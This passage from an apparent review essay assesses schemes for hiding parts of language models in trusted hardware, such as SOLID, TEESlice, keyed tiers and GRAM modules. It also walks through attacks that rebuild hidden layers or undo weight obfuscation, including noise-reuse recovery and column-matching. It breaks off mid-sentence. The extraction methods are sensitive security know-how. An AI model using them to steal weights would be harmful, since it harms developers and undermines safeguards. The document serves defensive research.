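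The transition comes at very different depths in other models. Mistral-7B and Phi-2 also have 32 layers. In Mistral-7B, the ratio stays near its minimum until the hidden layer is about three-quarters of the way up. In Phi-2, the ratio is 29% when the first two layers are hidden and 56% when the next two are. A developer who moved the hidden layers up even slightly could lose most of the protection. Hiding the very first layers was the only choice that worked on all four models.

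A fairly simple explanation fits these numbers. Training adjusts each layer to the vectors that the layer below produces. If the first layer is missing, the layers above it receive vectors unlike any they were trained on, and the attacker gets little use out of them until the replacement is nearly right. If the last layer is missing, the readable layers have already done most of the computation, and the replacement only has to turn their result into text.

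Hiding part of a layer works less well than hiding all of it. In the first layer of Llama2-7B, hiding one attention matrix, or 0.25% of the model's weights, left the ratio at 85%. Hiding all four attention matrices (about 1%) brought it to 56%, and hiding the whole layer (about 3%) brought it to 29%. Hiding half the model did no better, leaving the ratio at 30%. The copy also lost some skills before others. With 1% hidden, it could no longer solve any maths problems but still did better than chance on common-sense questions.

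Mistral-7B reached the floor with about 100 million weights hidden, fewer than a single layer contains. SOLID hides only whole layers, so the set it picks is not always the smallest that would work, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

### The transition-layer theorem

Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a transition layer must exist. They simplify each layer to

φ(X) = X + A X

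where X has one row per token and A is a table of attention weights. The layer computes A from X and from its own weights, and each row of A consists of positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer therefore adds to each token's vector a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. Repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike. If they all become identical, the output no longer distinguishes one token from another and the model is useless.

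The proof separates what the tokens' vectors have in common from the differences between them. According to two lemmas, every layer exactly doubles the common part and multiplies the differences by at most 1 + β, where β is between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the layer's weights are allowed to be.

Now suppose the developer hides the layer at position αL, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the attacker replaces it with an imperfect copy. As the number of layers L grows without limit, the theorem puts the transition at

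α* = log₂( 2 / (1 + β) )

If α < α*, the copy's output collapses to identical rows for almost any replacement weights, but if α > α*, it does not collapse for some models and inputs. In an 80-layer model, α* corresponds to the first 33 layers when β = 0.5 (α* = log₂(1.333), or about 0.415), and to only the first five when β = 0.9. The formula can locate the transition in a real model only if β is known, and Huang and colleagues locate it by running attacks.

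The theorem is heavily idealised. It assumes infinite depth and one hidden layer, while SOLID hides two layers in some models. Its simplified layer also omits the feed-forward network that follows attention in a real layer. Theorists often accept such simplifications when a result captures what causes the effect, but this one probably doesn't, because the paper's own lemmas imply that the original model would collapse too.

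The threshold comes from comparing two rates of growth:

(1 + β)^L for the differences, and 2^((1−α)L) for the common part

The first counts growth across all L layers. The second counts doublings only in the layers after the hidden one. But the doubling lemma holds for any weights, so it applies just as much to the layers before the hidden one and to the attacker's replacement. With those included, the common part grows by 2^L, and the differences shrink relative to it by a factor of

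((1 + β) / 2)^L

This tends to zero whatever α is. For β = 0.5 and 80 layers, it is about one ten-billionth. The calculation is the same whether or not anyone has replaced a layer, so the intact model's output also collapses to identical rows.

The exception is an input whose common part is exactly zero, because doubling zero still gives zero. The second half of the theorem, on late layers, uses such an input. By the same lemma, that input would avoid the collapse whichever layer was hidden, so the contrast between early and late layers comes from the choice of input. The proof of the doubling lemma is also flawed, because it treats the eigenvectors of A (the directions that A only stretches or shrinks) as perpendicular to one another, which isn't true of attention tables in general.

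Real Llama models don't give every token the same output, so something the simplification leaves out must prevent the collapse. The theorem therefore can't explain why the first layers are hard to replace. This doesn't affect the experiments, but they are the only evidence for SOLID, and no theory supports extending their results to models that nobody has attacked.

### Choosing how many layers to hide

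A developer could find the smallest safe set by repeatedly attacking its own model with different layers hidden. For a model with 70 billion weights, this would take a great deal of computation, since each attack means training the whole model. SOLID uses an estimate that takes less computation, called distillation difficulty. The developer replaces the candidate layers with random weights, runs the modified model on about 1,500 test examples without any training, and uses the average loss as the score. The loss is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability, so a high score means that the attacker would start a long way from a working copy.

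On Llama2-7B, the score is 11.1 with the first layer hidden, 11.2 with every layer hidden and 3.1 with only the 31st hidden. A model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.4 on the usual measure, so Llama2-7B without its first layer starts out slightly worse than that.

SOLID starts with the first layer and adds layers in order until the set's score is within 5% of the score for the fully hidden model. The resulting set had one layer for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and two for Llama2-70B, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5.

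The score predicts the outcome of attacks well on the larger models. Its correlation with the average distillation ratio is −0.98 on Llama2-7B and between −0.92 and −0.95 on Mistral-7B and the two Phi models. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with a proportionally worse copy. But these correlations come from hiding layers at different depths, so they mostly show that the score distinguishes early layers from late ones. It looks less precise for the harder task of deciding exactly when to stop.

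On Phi-2, for example, hiding SOLID's two layers gave a ratio of 23.9%, against 22.4% for full hiding. A 5% tolerance allows up to 23.5%, so the chosen set narrowly fails the test it was meant to pass. The score also seems noisy, because the paper's appendix lists both 9.33 and 11.26 for the same fully hidden Phi-1.5, a gap of about 20%, much wider than the tolerance.

This imprecision probably doesn't matter much for models like these. When Huang and colleagues varied the tolerance from 5% to 100%, the ratios hardly changed, because one or two layers were enough at almost any setting. A cautious developer could also hide one more layer than the score indicates.

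### A small model on which SOLID fails

Hiding a few layers worked even less well for OPT-350M, a model from Meta with 350 million weights. Hiding its first layers left the attacker with a ratio of 88.8%, and hiding a group of middle layers left about 81%. No small group came near the 61.1% achieved by hiding the whole model. The difficulty score predicted the results poorly, with a correlation of only −0.33. The second group of layers from the bottom had one of the highest scores, but hiding it produced the best copy, at 91.5%.

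The floor is high because OPT-350M is a weak model, with an average benchmark score of 25.0, and a useless copy gets 15.3 by guessing. The model's weakness doesn't so easily explain why hiding the first layers failed. With them hidden, the copy still averaged 22.2, so the attacker recovered about 70% of what the model could do beyond guessing.

Huang and colleagues present this as a limit of their score on small, shallow models. Depth alone can't explain the failure, because Phi-1.5 also has 24 layers and SOLID works on it. Size may explain it, since Phi-1.5 has nearly four times as many weights, but one failure isn't enough to tell. Until someone finds the cause, a developer would be unwise to rely on the score without also attacking its own model at least once. That reduces the saving, though one attack still takes far less computation than a search.

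### Old models, and a dispute about depth

OPT dates from 2022, and Llama 2, Mistral-7B and both Phi models from 2023. All are much weaker than the models a developer would now go to this trouble to protect. There seems to be no published test of SOLID on a newer model. Later work on partial protection has also tended to use models of this generation. For example, Nayan, Zhang and Sun (2025) tested the scheme in *SecureInfer* on a version of Llama 2 with only four layers.

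There is some reason to expect the result to carry over to other models, since it held from 1.3 billion weights to 70 billion and in three model families from different developers. But among models of equal depth, the transition layer ranged from the bottom of the stack to three-quarters of the way up, so its position clearly depends on details of architecture or training that nobody has identified. A newer model's transition layer could be so low that even securing the second layer would give little protection. A developer considering SOLID for a current model should repeat the experiment, which is not especially difficult.

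Nayan and colleagues object to choosing layers by depth. They argue that this suits image classifiers, whose successive layers have fairly distinct functions, but not language models, which spread information across many layers, attention heads and token positions. Their scheme instead protects certain components in every layer, including the attention projections, the feed-forward blocks and the small adapters that hold the results of fine-tuning.

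Nayan and colleagues' criticism is fair to DarkneTZ, which they name, but less convincing against SOLID. They point out that the layers of a language model depend closely on one another, and this may be why removing the first one disables the rest. Their tests don't resolve the question, because they compare the scheme with running the whole model on a GPU, on a central processor or in a TEE, not with hiding the first layers.

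Other schemes disguise the weights they leave outside the TEE, so that the customer's GPU can compute with them but the customer can't use them. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the hidden structure behind many such disguises and builds accurate copies. SOLID leaves the exposed layers readable, so an attacker has no disguise to undo. Its security depends entirely on the attacker having nothing better than random weights to replace the missing layers.

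## The case for separating the sensitive part before training

Huang and colleagues did not test SOLID against an attacker who already has a good public model. Zhang and colleagues designed TEESlice to defend against that attacker. In their approach, which they call partition before training, the developer exposes only a public model, so an attacker learns nothing new from the readable weights.

### How TEESlice builds the private part

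Zhang and colleagues call the public model the backbone. They used ResNet18, an image classifier that anyone can download. The developer adds small networks, called slices, to the backbone. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a layer at most two places further on. A slice is 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds.

The developer trains the slices on the private data and keeps the backbone's weights fixed. Each slice has a number, α, that multiplies its output. Training adjusts α along with the slice's weights and penalises complexity, so a slice that contributes little ends up with a small α.

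At this point there are too many slices to fit in a small TEE, so the developer prunes them:

1. Remove every slice whose α is below 0.05.
2. Measure the model's accuracy. If it is above the tolerated level, save this version and remove the few slices with the smallest α.
3. Retrain the remaining slices and go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds. If accuracy has dropped too far, retrain without removing anything.

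The tolerated level is

ACC_tol = (1 − δ) · ACC_vic

where ACC_vic is the accuracy of an ordinary model trained on the same data and δ is 1%. If the ordinary model scores 90%, pruning can continue while the sliced model scores above 89.1%. The developer doesn't need to attack the model after each round, because the slices hold all the private information however few of them remain.

When the model runs, the TEE computes the slices and the backbone's non-linear steps, and the GPU does the backbone's heavy multiplications. The vectors that pass between them could give the slices away, since an attacker who recorded what went into and came out of a slice could train a replacement. The TEE therefore adds random numbers, r, to each vector h before sending it out. The GPU's operation g is linear, so the TEE can remove the effect afterwards:

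g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

Suppose g multiplies by 3, the true value is 7 and the random number is 50. The GPU receives 57 and returns 171. The TEE subtracts 150, which it worked out in advance, and gets 21. It can also check the GPU's answers with a randomised test that takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

### How well it worked on small models

Zhang and colleagues' main tests covered three image classifiers and four image datasets. Compared with copies stolen from a fully sealed model, copies stolen from a TEESlice model were on average about 1.2 times as accurate, and copies stolen from an unprotected model were more than four times as accurate. Membership inference against TEESlice did no better than chance.

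The claim that TEESlice is as secure as sealing the whole model is therefore slightly overstated. In one case, where a model called VGG16 sorted pictures into ten classes, the thief's copy scored 31% when TEESlice protected the model and 15% when the whole model was sealed. But the original scored 93%, so neither copy would be much use to a thief.

The claim of ten times less overhead is well supported for attacks that copy the model. TEESlice ran about 5% of the computation in the TEE, whereas earlier schemes needed between 82% and 95% to match a sealed model. The advantage is smaller against membership inference, because DarkneTZ, which hides only the deepest layers, needed 16.5%.

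"No accuracy loss" describes an average. The sliced models lost 0.34% of their accuracy on average, excluding AlexNet, an old model that improved because the backbone was better than the original. But one model fell from 79.9% to 76.8% on a dataset with 100 classes, well beyond the 1% loss that the pruning rule should allow.

Zhang and colleagues also tested BART, a small language model, on three text-classification tasks. The copies averaged 55.5% against TEESlice, 56.1% against full sealing and 81.5% with no protection. Like the image classifiers, BART returned only a label, so these results don't show how TEESlice would protect a model that writes text.

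### The difficulty with attention

The extended 2024 paper, *TEESlice*, adapts the design to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Its slices are LoRA adapters, which are commonly used to fine-tune models with less compute. LoRA leaves a table of d × d weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, d × r and r × d. With d = 768 and r = 4, LoRA adds 6,144 weights to the original 589,824.

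The paper's main results come from vision transformers, which classify pictures, though it presents them as evidence that the scheme works for large language models. The slices took up only 0.09% of the computation, and accuracy hardly changed. The 0.09% leaves out the TEE's other work, and the paper reports no attacks on these models.

Masking also works less well on transformers. In attention, the network multiplies two tables, q and k, that both depend on the user's input. If the TEE masks them with random tables a and b, the GPU computes

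(q + a)(k + b) = qk + qb + ak + ab

The TEE needs qk, but it can prepare only the ab term in advance. Computing qb and ak takes about as much work as computing qk directly, so using the GPU saves nothing. The paper suggests replacing some attention steps with a linear substitute that masking can handle. Replacing all of them would badly harm performance, and the paper gives no separate results for replacing some. The slices look easy to build for a language model, but nobody has shown that this design can run the rest of the model quickly without exposing them.

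### Publishing every weight and keeping back a key

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep a capability private while publishing all the weights. Anyone can run the published file, which the paper calls a "tiered language model". Authorised users also receive a key, which lists pairs of attention heads and neurons to swap between layers. The swaps affect about 5% of the weights and turn the published model into a second one with extra abilities.

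A developer can't add a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues shuffled 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary open-weight model, its score on the MMLU exam fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore train the public and keyed arrangements of the weights together from the start on public text. Only the keyed model's errors update the swappable weights, while both models' errors update the rest. This trains the public model to rely mostly on weights the key doesn't move.

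The developer then freezes those weights and trains only the swappable ones on private data, minimising

L = L_priv + β · KL

L_priv is the keyed model's error on the private data. KL measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted since this stage began, and β, set to 0.1, is the weight on that drift.

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights and gave them three kinds of private ability:

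| Private ability | Keyed model | Public model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish text | Improved steadily | No improvement |
| Following instructions | Win rate above 85% | Win rate about 15% |
| Facts about 400 invented people | Recalled all | Recalled none |

Another language model judged the win rates. A version with three keys learned German, Turkish and Spanish in separate tiers, with almost no change to the public model. Training the keyed model on every twentieth step increased computation by about 5%. In a separate comparison, the public model needed roughly 6% more steps to match an ordinary one.

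The tests of whether an attacker could extract the private material used only the invented people. An attacker who trained the public model on half of the biographies learned nothing about the other half, even after 100 passes. Someone with part of the key recovered almost nothing until they had more than 90% of it. These are good results for secret facts but weaker evidence about skills, because knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help anyone guess another's, whereas learning some Spanish makes it easier for a model to learn more. It would be useful to test whether the public model learns Spanish unusually fast.

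El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they tried few attacks, worked at small scale and have no proof of security, so the "without risks" in their title is an aspiration. Training also tends to leave the swappable neurons with smaller weights, and a simple detector found them with moderate success. Finding them doesn't reveal which ones to swap, but it narrows the search.

The key's small size makes it convenient but also easier to steal. El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 266 kibibytes. RAND's proposed limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would delay the theft of a large model for decades, but this key could get out in about 40 minutes. A customer running the keyed model on ordinary hardware could also work out the key by comparing the rearranged weights with the published file. The method therefore protects the private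 ability from people who were never meant to have it, but the developer would still need a TEE to protect it from a paying customer.

### Modules that a developer can remove

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method that puts each sensitive subject in a part of the model that the developer can delete before release. GRAM adds a small module for each subject to the feed-forward network in every layer. Text about virology, for example, activates and trains the virology module while the other modules stay off. General text trains the shared core. Deleting the virology module should then leave a model that knows little virology.

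They compare this with filtering, which means training a separate model that never sees the sensitive text. Their measure is the compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The clearest figures come from a small model trained on children's stories, with four story topics standing in for sensitive subjects:

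| Method | Other topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The last column shows what happened when an attacker retrained the model on a few examples of the missing topics. Unlearning, which tries to erase a topic from a finished model, failed almost completely. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as a model that had never been trained on the topic. The removed topics still score fairly high under every method because children's stories share so much language.

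GRAM again matched filtering when tested on real subjects. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM produced five versions of the model with the compute needed to train one. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removal became more effective as size increased.

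GRAM doesn't meet TEESlice's standard of never exposing weights trained on sensitive data. In the 800-million-weight model, about half of the sensitive batches also updated the shared core, because this improves the model. In the stories test, stopping those updates lowered the ratio to 0.69 for removed topics but also to 0.90 for other topics. A developer worried about dangerous knowledge might accept some leakage into the core, but one training on patient records should not.

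### What separation can protect

Separation works best when the private part comes from data that nobody else has. An attacker who steals a hospital model's backbone can't retrain the missing slices without the hospital's records. Keeping a dangerous skill such as virology out of a published model makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it. Roland and colleagues took their virology papers from a public repository, so an attacker could download the same papers and train the published core on them. Their simulated attacker used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped one to recover part of the ability even from a filtered model.

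The developer also has to decide before training what is sensitive, and be able to recognise it in the data. The labels don't have to be perfect. When Roland and colleagues removed half of them, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering, apparently because the modules also absorbed related unlabelled text. But labels don't help with an ability that the developer discovers only after training. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview after finding how good it was at attacking software, and by then it would have been too late to add a module.

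Some abilities also can't be separated. Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no method that works cleanly when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a wanted one. Finding security flaws in software probably depends on much the same understanding as writing it, so removing one ability without harming the other looks difficult. Nuclear physics seems a more promising candidate for separation.

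A scheme like TEESlice also needs a public backbone that is good enough for the task and private parts that can influence the backbone throughout. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier scheme, eNNclave, that combined public early layers with a single private layer at the end. Its accuracy fell by 34% on average.

### Whether a frontier model can be divided this way

A frontier developer has no public backbone as good as its own model, but it could make one with the LoRA method in the table above. The developer trains a base model on filtered data, freezes it and adds an adapter for each sensitive subject. On the real subjects, this method did about as well as GRAM, although it did worse when several adapters were active at once. The developer could publish the base and run the adapters in a TEE.

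Separating the sensitive part could plausibly remove some of a frontier model's dangers, but it probably can't isolate the model's commercial value, because customers pay mostly for the base. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, general text made up 99% of the training data, and the modules held only what was learned from the remaining 1%. Customers buy a frontier model because it reasons, writes and programs well across many subjects, and those abilities would be in the part the developer gave away.

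A developer might instead publish the pretrained model and keep back what later training adds. El Feghali and colleagues' experiment with instructions is a small example, since 5% of the weights were enough to hold the difference. But they used a public set of instructions, so anyone could have trained the public model in the same way. The idea would be more useful if the later training were expensive and relied on private data. El Feghali and colleagues didn't test that, and neither did Roland and colleagues, who don't know whether later training would strengthen or erode the separation GRAM creates.

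Separation may be more useful to a frontier developer as an addition to full sealing. The developer could leave out the modules for nuclear physics and cybersecurity, which a hospital doesn't need, and seal the rest of the model on the hospital's machines. Anyone who broke the seal would still get a valuable general model, but they would have to rebuild the missing abilities.

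## Whether partial protection survives a determined attacker

Partial protection fails if the customer can rebuild the hidden part. Attackers have done this to most of the schemes researchers have tested, usually by starting from a public model closely related to the protected one. SOLID has resisted attack so far, but its attackers had to start the missing layers from random weights.

### Filling the gap with a public model

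In the broadest test, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 schemes published between 2018 and 2023, sorted ten of them into the five kinds described earlier, and attacked one scheme of each kind. The protected models were image classifiers that a developer had made by training public models further on private data.

The attacker works out which public model the developer started from and downloads it. They copy the protected model's readable weights into it, leaving public weights only where the protected model's are hidden. They then have the protected model label a set of pictures less than 1% the size of its training data, and train the patched model on those labels. If the whole model is sealed, the attacker has no weights to copy and trains the unmodified public model on the labels instead.

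The table compares the accuracy of the resulting copies with that of copies made from a sealed model, averaged over three classifiers and four datasets.

| Scheme | What the TEE holds | Copy's accuracy (sealed model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 3.76 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 3.91 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 |
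| ShadowNet | Non-linear operations, with the other weights disguised outside | 4.28 |
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 |

In their summary, Zhang and colleagues report results for the partial schemes of 3.76 to 3.92 times the sealed baseline, compared with 4.24 times for an unprotected model. That range excludes Serdab and ShadowNet, which did worse. The detailed results give a slightly higher figure of 4.28 for an unprotected model. ShadowNet was no better than leaving the model in the open, because the attacker could recover 95% of its disguised weights.

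On a set of pictures in ten classes, the copy of the sealed ResNet18 classifier was right 20% of the time. Copies of the partly protected models were right 88% to 94% of the time, and the unprotected model was right 96% of the time. Choosing the best of the five schemes for each model and dataset would have helped only a little, since the copies' accuracy would still have averaged 3.54 times the sealed baseline.

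Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that private training changes weights throughout the network, so the part outside the TEE leaks information however the developer divides the model. An attacker can get the rest from the public model, whose version of a protected layer is presumably close enough to the private one that a little training makes up the difference.

Hiding more of the model helps, but the amount needed is hard to predict because it can vary with the dataset, even for the same network. For the classifier AlexNet, hiding the deepest layers matched full sealing on two datasets once the TEE did 39% of the computation. On the other two, the TEE had to do all of it.

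Zhang and colleagues repeated this search for the four schemes that allow the hidden part of the model to vary in size, testing each on 12 pairs of model and dataset. In 35 of the 48 cases, every setting they tried that left part of the model exposed gave weaker protection than sealing the whole model. A developer who ran this search would often find no way to save anything without weakening the protection.

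The exact figures may not apply to large language models, but the method of attack carries over easily. If a company fine-tunes Llama on hospital records and hides a few layers of the result, its customers can still download the original Llama. A model built from scratch has no public base model, which rules out the simplest version of the attack.

### Reused noise in scrambled models

Other schemes put nearly all the weights outside the TEE but scramble them first. TransLinkGuard, for example, shuffles the weights and keeps the key to the shuffle in the TEE. The GPU computes with the shuffled weights, and at certain steps the TEE must reorder the data to match. The machine's owner could otherwise work out the shuffle by watching the data go in and out, so the TEE adds random noise to the data before sending it out and subtracts the noise's effect afterwards.

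To subtract the noise from the GPU's result, the TEE needs mW, where m is the noise and W is the table of weights. Calculating mW takes as much work as the multiplication given to the GPU. Saini, Jiang and Liu timed this on an 8-billion-weight Llama model in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. With fresh noise and a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 187 seconds.

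A shortcut reduces the wait to 3.6 seconds. When the system starts, the TEE prepares K noise vectors, n₁ to n_K, and works out the effect of each. For every query it then mixes them in new random proportions:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K

mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_K W)

The noise is mixed in new proportions each time, but always from the same ten stored vectors. In the 8-billion-weight model, each vector is a list of 14,336 numbers, so truly random noise could vary in 14,336 independent directions, while this noise varies in only ten. Someone who sees enough of this noise can learn those ten directions and separate the noise from the data, which exposes the shuffle. Reusing a secret key is a well-known form of the same mistake in cryptography.

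Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of the 8-billion-weight model in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a 405-billion-weight Llama model took about 101 minutes, using a single-threaded program. The rebuilt 8-billion-weight model scored 82.34% on a maths test, the same as the original. It ran 13 times faster than the protected version because it no longer needed the TEE.

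Unlike Zhang and colleagues' attack, this attack doesn't need a public model, so it would work equally well on a model built from scratch. Storing more noise vectors only lengthens the attack in proportion, and a TEE with 128 megabytes of memory can hold at most 56 per layer for the 8-billion-weight model. Mixing a random selection of the vectors each time doesn't help either. The same flaw also let Saini and colleagues identify the hidden test inputs that SOTER uses to check the GPU's work, so an attacker controlling the GPU could return correct results for those inputs and falsify all the others.

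Saini and colleagues ran their attacks on simulated protocols, and the version of TransLinkGuard they attacked used the shortcut. They argue that no version could run a large model at a usable speed without the shortcut. That seems right for the hardware they measured, but it means their finding is more about schemes built this way than about scrambling in general. TEESlice also masks its data with random numbers, but its design calls for a new mask each time.

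### Repairs that lasted a year

Researchers have repaired scrambling schemes several times, and others have broken the repairs. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues broke five lightweight schemes in 2025 with an attack called ArrowMatch and proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak. Liu and colleagues then broke ArrowCloak.

Each column in a table of weights can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Further training on private data turns the arrows only slightly from their directions in the public model. Shuffling changes their order and scaling changes their length, but neither turns them, so ArrowMatch could match each disguised arrow to its public counterpart. ArrowCloak turns the arrows by adding some multiple of the same secret arrow to every column in the table. Reusing that arrow leaves a pattern across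 the columns that an attacker can find and remove.

Liu and colleagues rebuilt the classifiers using only the public model and the disguised weights, without querying the protected model. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

Wang and colleagues had also argued mathematically that nobody could undo ArrowCloak's disguise efficiently. They expressed the task as a case of "learning with errors", a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Liu and colleagues point out that this argument runs in the wrong direction, since many easy problems can also be expressed as special cases of hard ones. To show that ArrowCloak was secure, Wang and colleagues would have had to prove that anyone who could break it could also solve learning with errors.

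More secret arrows make the attack harder. On a test where the language model BERT sorts sentences into positive and negative, a copy agreed with the original 95.5% of the time when the disguise used 64 arrows. With 512 arrows, agreement fell to 48%, which is no better than tossing a coin, so a thief who wanted a working copy would have failed. Liu and colleagues stress that the leak remained, since they could still match almost every column.

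Correcting for 512 arrows takes the TEE more work than doing the original calculation itself. Multiplying one token's vector by one of BERT's 768-by-768 tables takes about 590,000 multiplications, while the correction takes about 790,000.

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, attacked the whole family at once. They showed that the weight disguises in seven published schemes are all cases of one formula:

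W′ = (W + S + L) D Π

Here W is the original table of weights, S changes a few scattered entries, L adds multiples of a few secret vectors, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. An attack on the full formula therefore covers every combination of these changes. Regular key changes help this attack, because each one gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights to compare with the last. Many schemes use them to keep attackers from studying one disguise for long.

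Across five published partial-protection schemes, an attacker's copies were on average 1.45 times as accurate as copies of a fully sealed model. For an unprotected model, the figure was 1.46. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights, and all were public models further trained for classification.

Zhou and colleagues then proposed a repair that blends columns and rows together, so that no exposed arrow corresponds to a single original. It brought the average down to 1.00, the same as sealing the model. Individual results ranged from 0.78 to 1.31, so in at least one case the disguised weights may still have helped the attacker. ArrowCloak had looked equally good when it was tested only against ArrowMatch, and Zhou and colleagues tested their repair only against the attack they had built for the older schemes. They don't claim that it would withstand an attack designed for it.

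Repairing a scrambling scheme also doesn't protect models that customers already have. A customer who saved disguised weights in 2025 could have applied the 2026 attacks to them. A developer therefore needs a scheme they expect to hold for as long as the model is worth stealing.

### What a tie at the guessing floor shows

SOLID uses no disguise, so these attacks don't apply to it. Its claim to match full protection rests on scores like these, from Huang and colleagues' tests on Llama2-70B (in per cent):

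| Test | Guessing | Copy, SOLID | Copy, fully secured | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (two options) | 50 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 80.7 |
| Winogrande (two options) | 50 | 51.2 | 51.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU (four options) | 25 | 23.2 | 23.0 | 63.1 |
| Maths word problems | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 53.2 |

Both copies scored about as well as guessing, so a measure that subtracts the guessing score from both the copy's score and the original's would be about zero for both SOLID and full protection.

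If attacks on a partly secured model and a fully secured one both score zero, both attacks failed, but the scores don't show how close either came to succeeding. Rebuilding two layers to fit 78 finished ones should be far easier than rebuilding all 80, and a test that both attacks fail can't detect that difference.

The same attack worked well against DarkneTZ, so the tests are still good evidence that the first layers are harder to replace than the last ones, at least for an attacker who starts with random weights and a modest amount of data.

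The attack was modest. On Llama2-70B, it used about 1,200 updates to train two layers with well over a billion weights between them. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was suited to adjusting a finished model. Huang and colleagues report that the attack's training error had levelled off by the end. This is somewhat reassuring, but error can also level off because training is stuck.

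The attack set held at most 26 million tokens, far too few for the attack to succeed against the fully secured model. Any scheme that defeats such an attack will do as well as full protection in this test, however much weaker it is.

In the tests with up to 500,000 examples on Llama2-7B, SOLID's overall ratio barely changed, but its general-ability part (MMLU and the BBH reasoning tasks) rose at every step, from 28.3% to 30.8%. That could be noise or an early sign that the copy has begun to learn. Figures for a fully secured model at the larger dataset sizes would help distinguish the two, but the comparison doesn't include them.

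A shortage of data is a less plausible explanation for the failure of SEM, the attack that uses the vectors leaving the hidden layers. Llama2-7B's first layer has about 200 million weights and outputs 4,096 numbers per token. If the 51,000 examples averaged 100 tokens each, the attacker would have recorded about 20 billion numbers, or 100 for each unknown weight. Many of those numbers would be largely redundant, but the training method still seems the likely cause, and a better one would probably produce a usable layer.

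### Attackers who don't start from nothing

Nobody who wanted to copy a good language model would start from random weights. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a thief who copies a Qwen model by training a Llama model on its output, on the grounds that real attackers usually use a model from a different family. In Zhou and colleagues' attack on a sealed model, the attacker also starts from a public model. Zhuotao Liu, one of Zhou's co-authors, also worked on SOLID.

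The model an attacker starts from makes a large difference, as Huang and colleagues' own figures show. Mistral-7B, one of the models they tested, is free to download. It scored about 62% on MMLU, against 63% for Llama2-70B, and 38% on maths, against 53%, and it scored higher than Llama2-70B on code. Someone who wanted a substitute for a sealed Llama2-70B could have downloaded Mistral-7B and had 99% of the sealed model's MMLU score and 72% of its maths score without ever querying it. In the fully secured baseline, the attacker gets 36.5% of the MMLU score and roughly none of the maths score.

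The "upper limit" of security in these tests is therefore much too high for a realistic attacker. This counts against full protection as well as SOLID, since sealing a model can't stop customers from using a rival's. A fair comparison should start both attackers with the best public model available and measure how much the readable layers add.

If a protected model was built from a public one, the public model's weights probably help an attacker a lot. The Llama2-70B that Huang and colleagues protected was the chat version, which Meta made by training the public base model further. An attacker could take the first two layers of the base model, put them under the 78 readable layers of the chat model, and train the combined model briefly so that the two parts work together. There seems to be no published test of this attack against SOLID.

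The nearest evidence is the result for Serdab, which also hides the first layers. In Huang and colleagues' study, the attackers started those layers from random weights and failed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, they started from a public model and got a copy about four times as accurate as one made from a sealed model. The studies also differ in other ways, since one used language models and the other image classifiers, so the starting point may not explain all of the gap. But it seems the most likely cause, and a developer that has adapted a public model shouldn't rely on SOLID until someone has ruled it out.

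A model built from scratch is harder to attack because the layers hidden in the TEE have no public counterpart. The first layers of another model would produce vectors that the readable layers can't use. An attacker could try training a small converter to make those vectors usable, or training new layers to imitate the vectors that leave the TEE.

A project at Apple suggests that imitation can work with enough effort. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) wanted to publish models that are expensive for others to retrain, so they replaced a large block in every layer of a finished model with a network of a quite different shape. They first trained each replacement to reproduce the original block's output, then trained the replacements together to match the original model's logits. The new model was almost as capable as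 the original, and the gap shrank with more training.

Huang and colleagues tried similar kinds of training against SOLID, in SEM and FT-closed, but only separately. Combining the two would be a natural next step. Apple had an advantage because it owned the original model and could record the input and output of every block. An attacker on SOLID can still record the hidden layers' output and already knows the input text.

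### Measuring the cost of a copy

A better test would keep raising the attacker's budget until the copies worked. Sakamoto and colleagues define the strength of their own lock in roughly this way. Adapted to copying, the measure is

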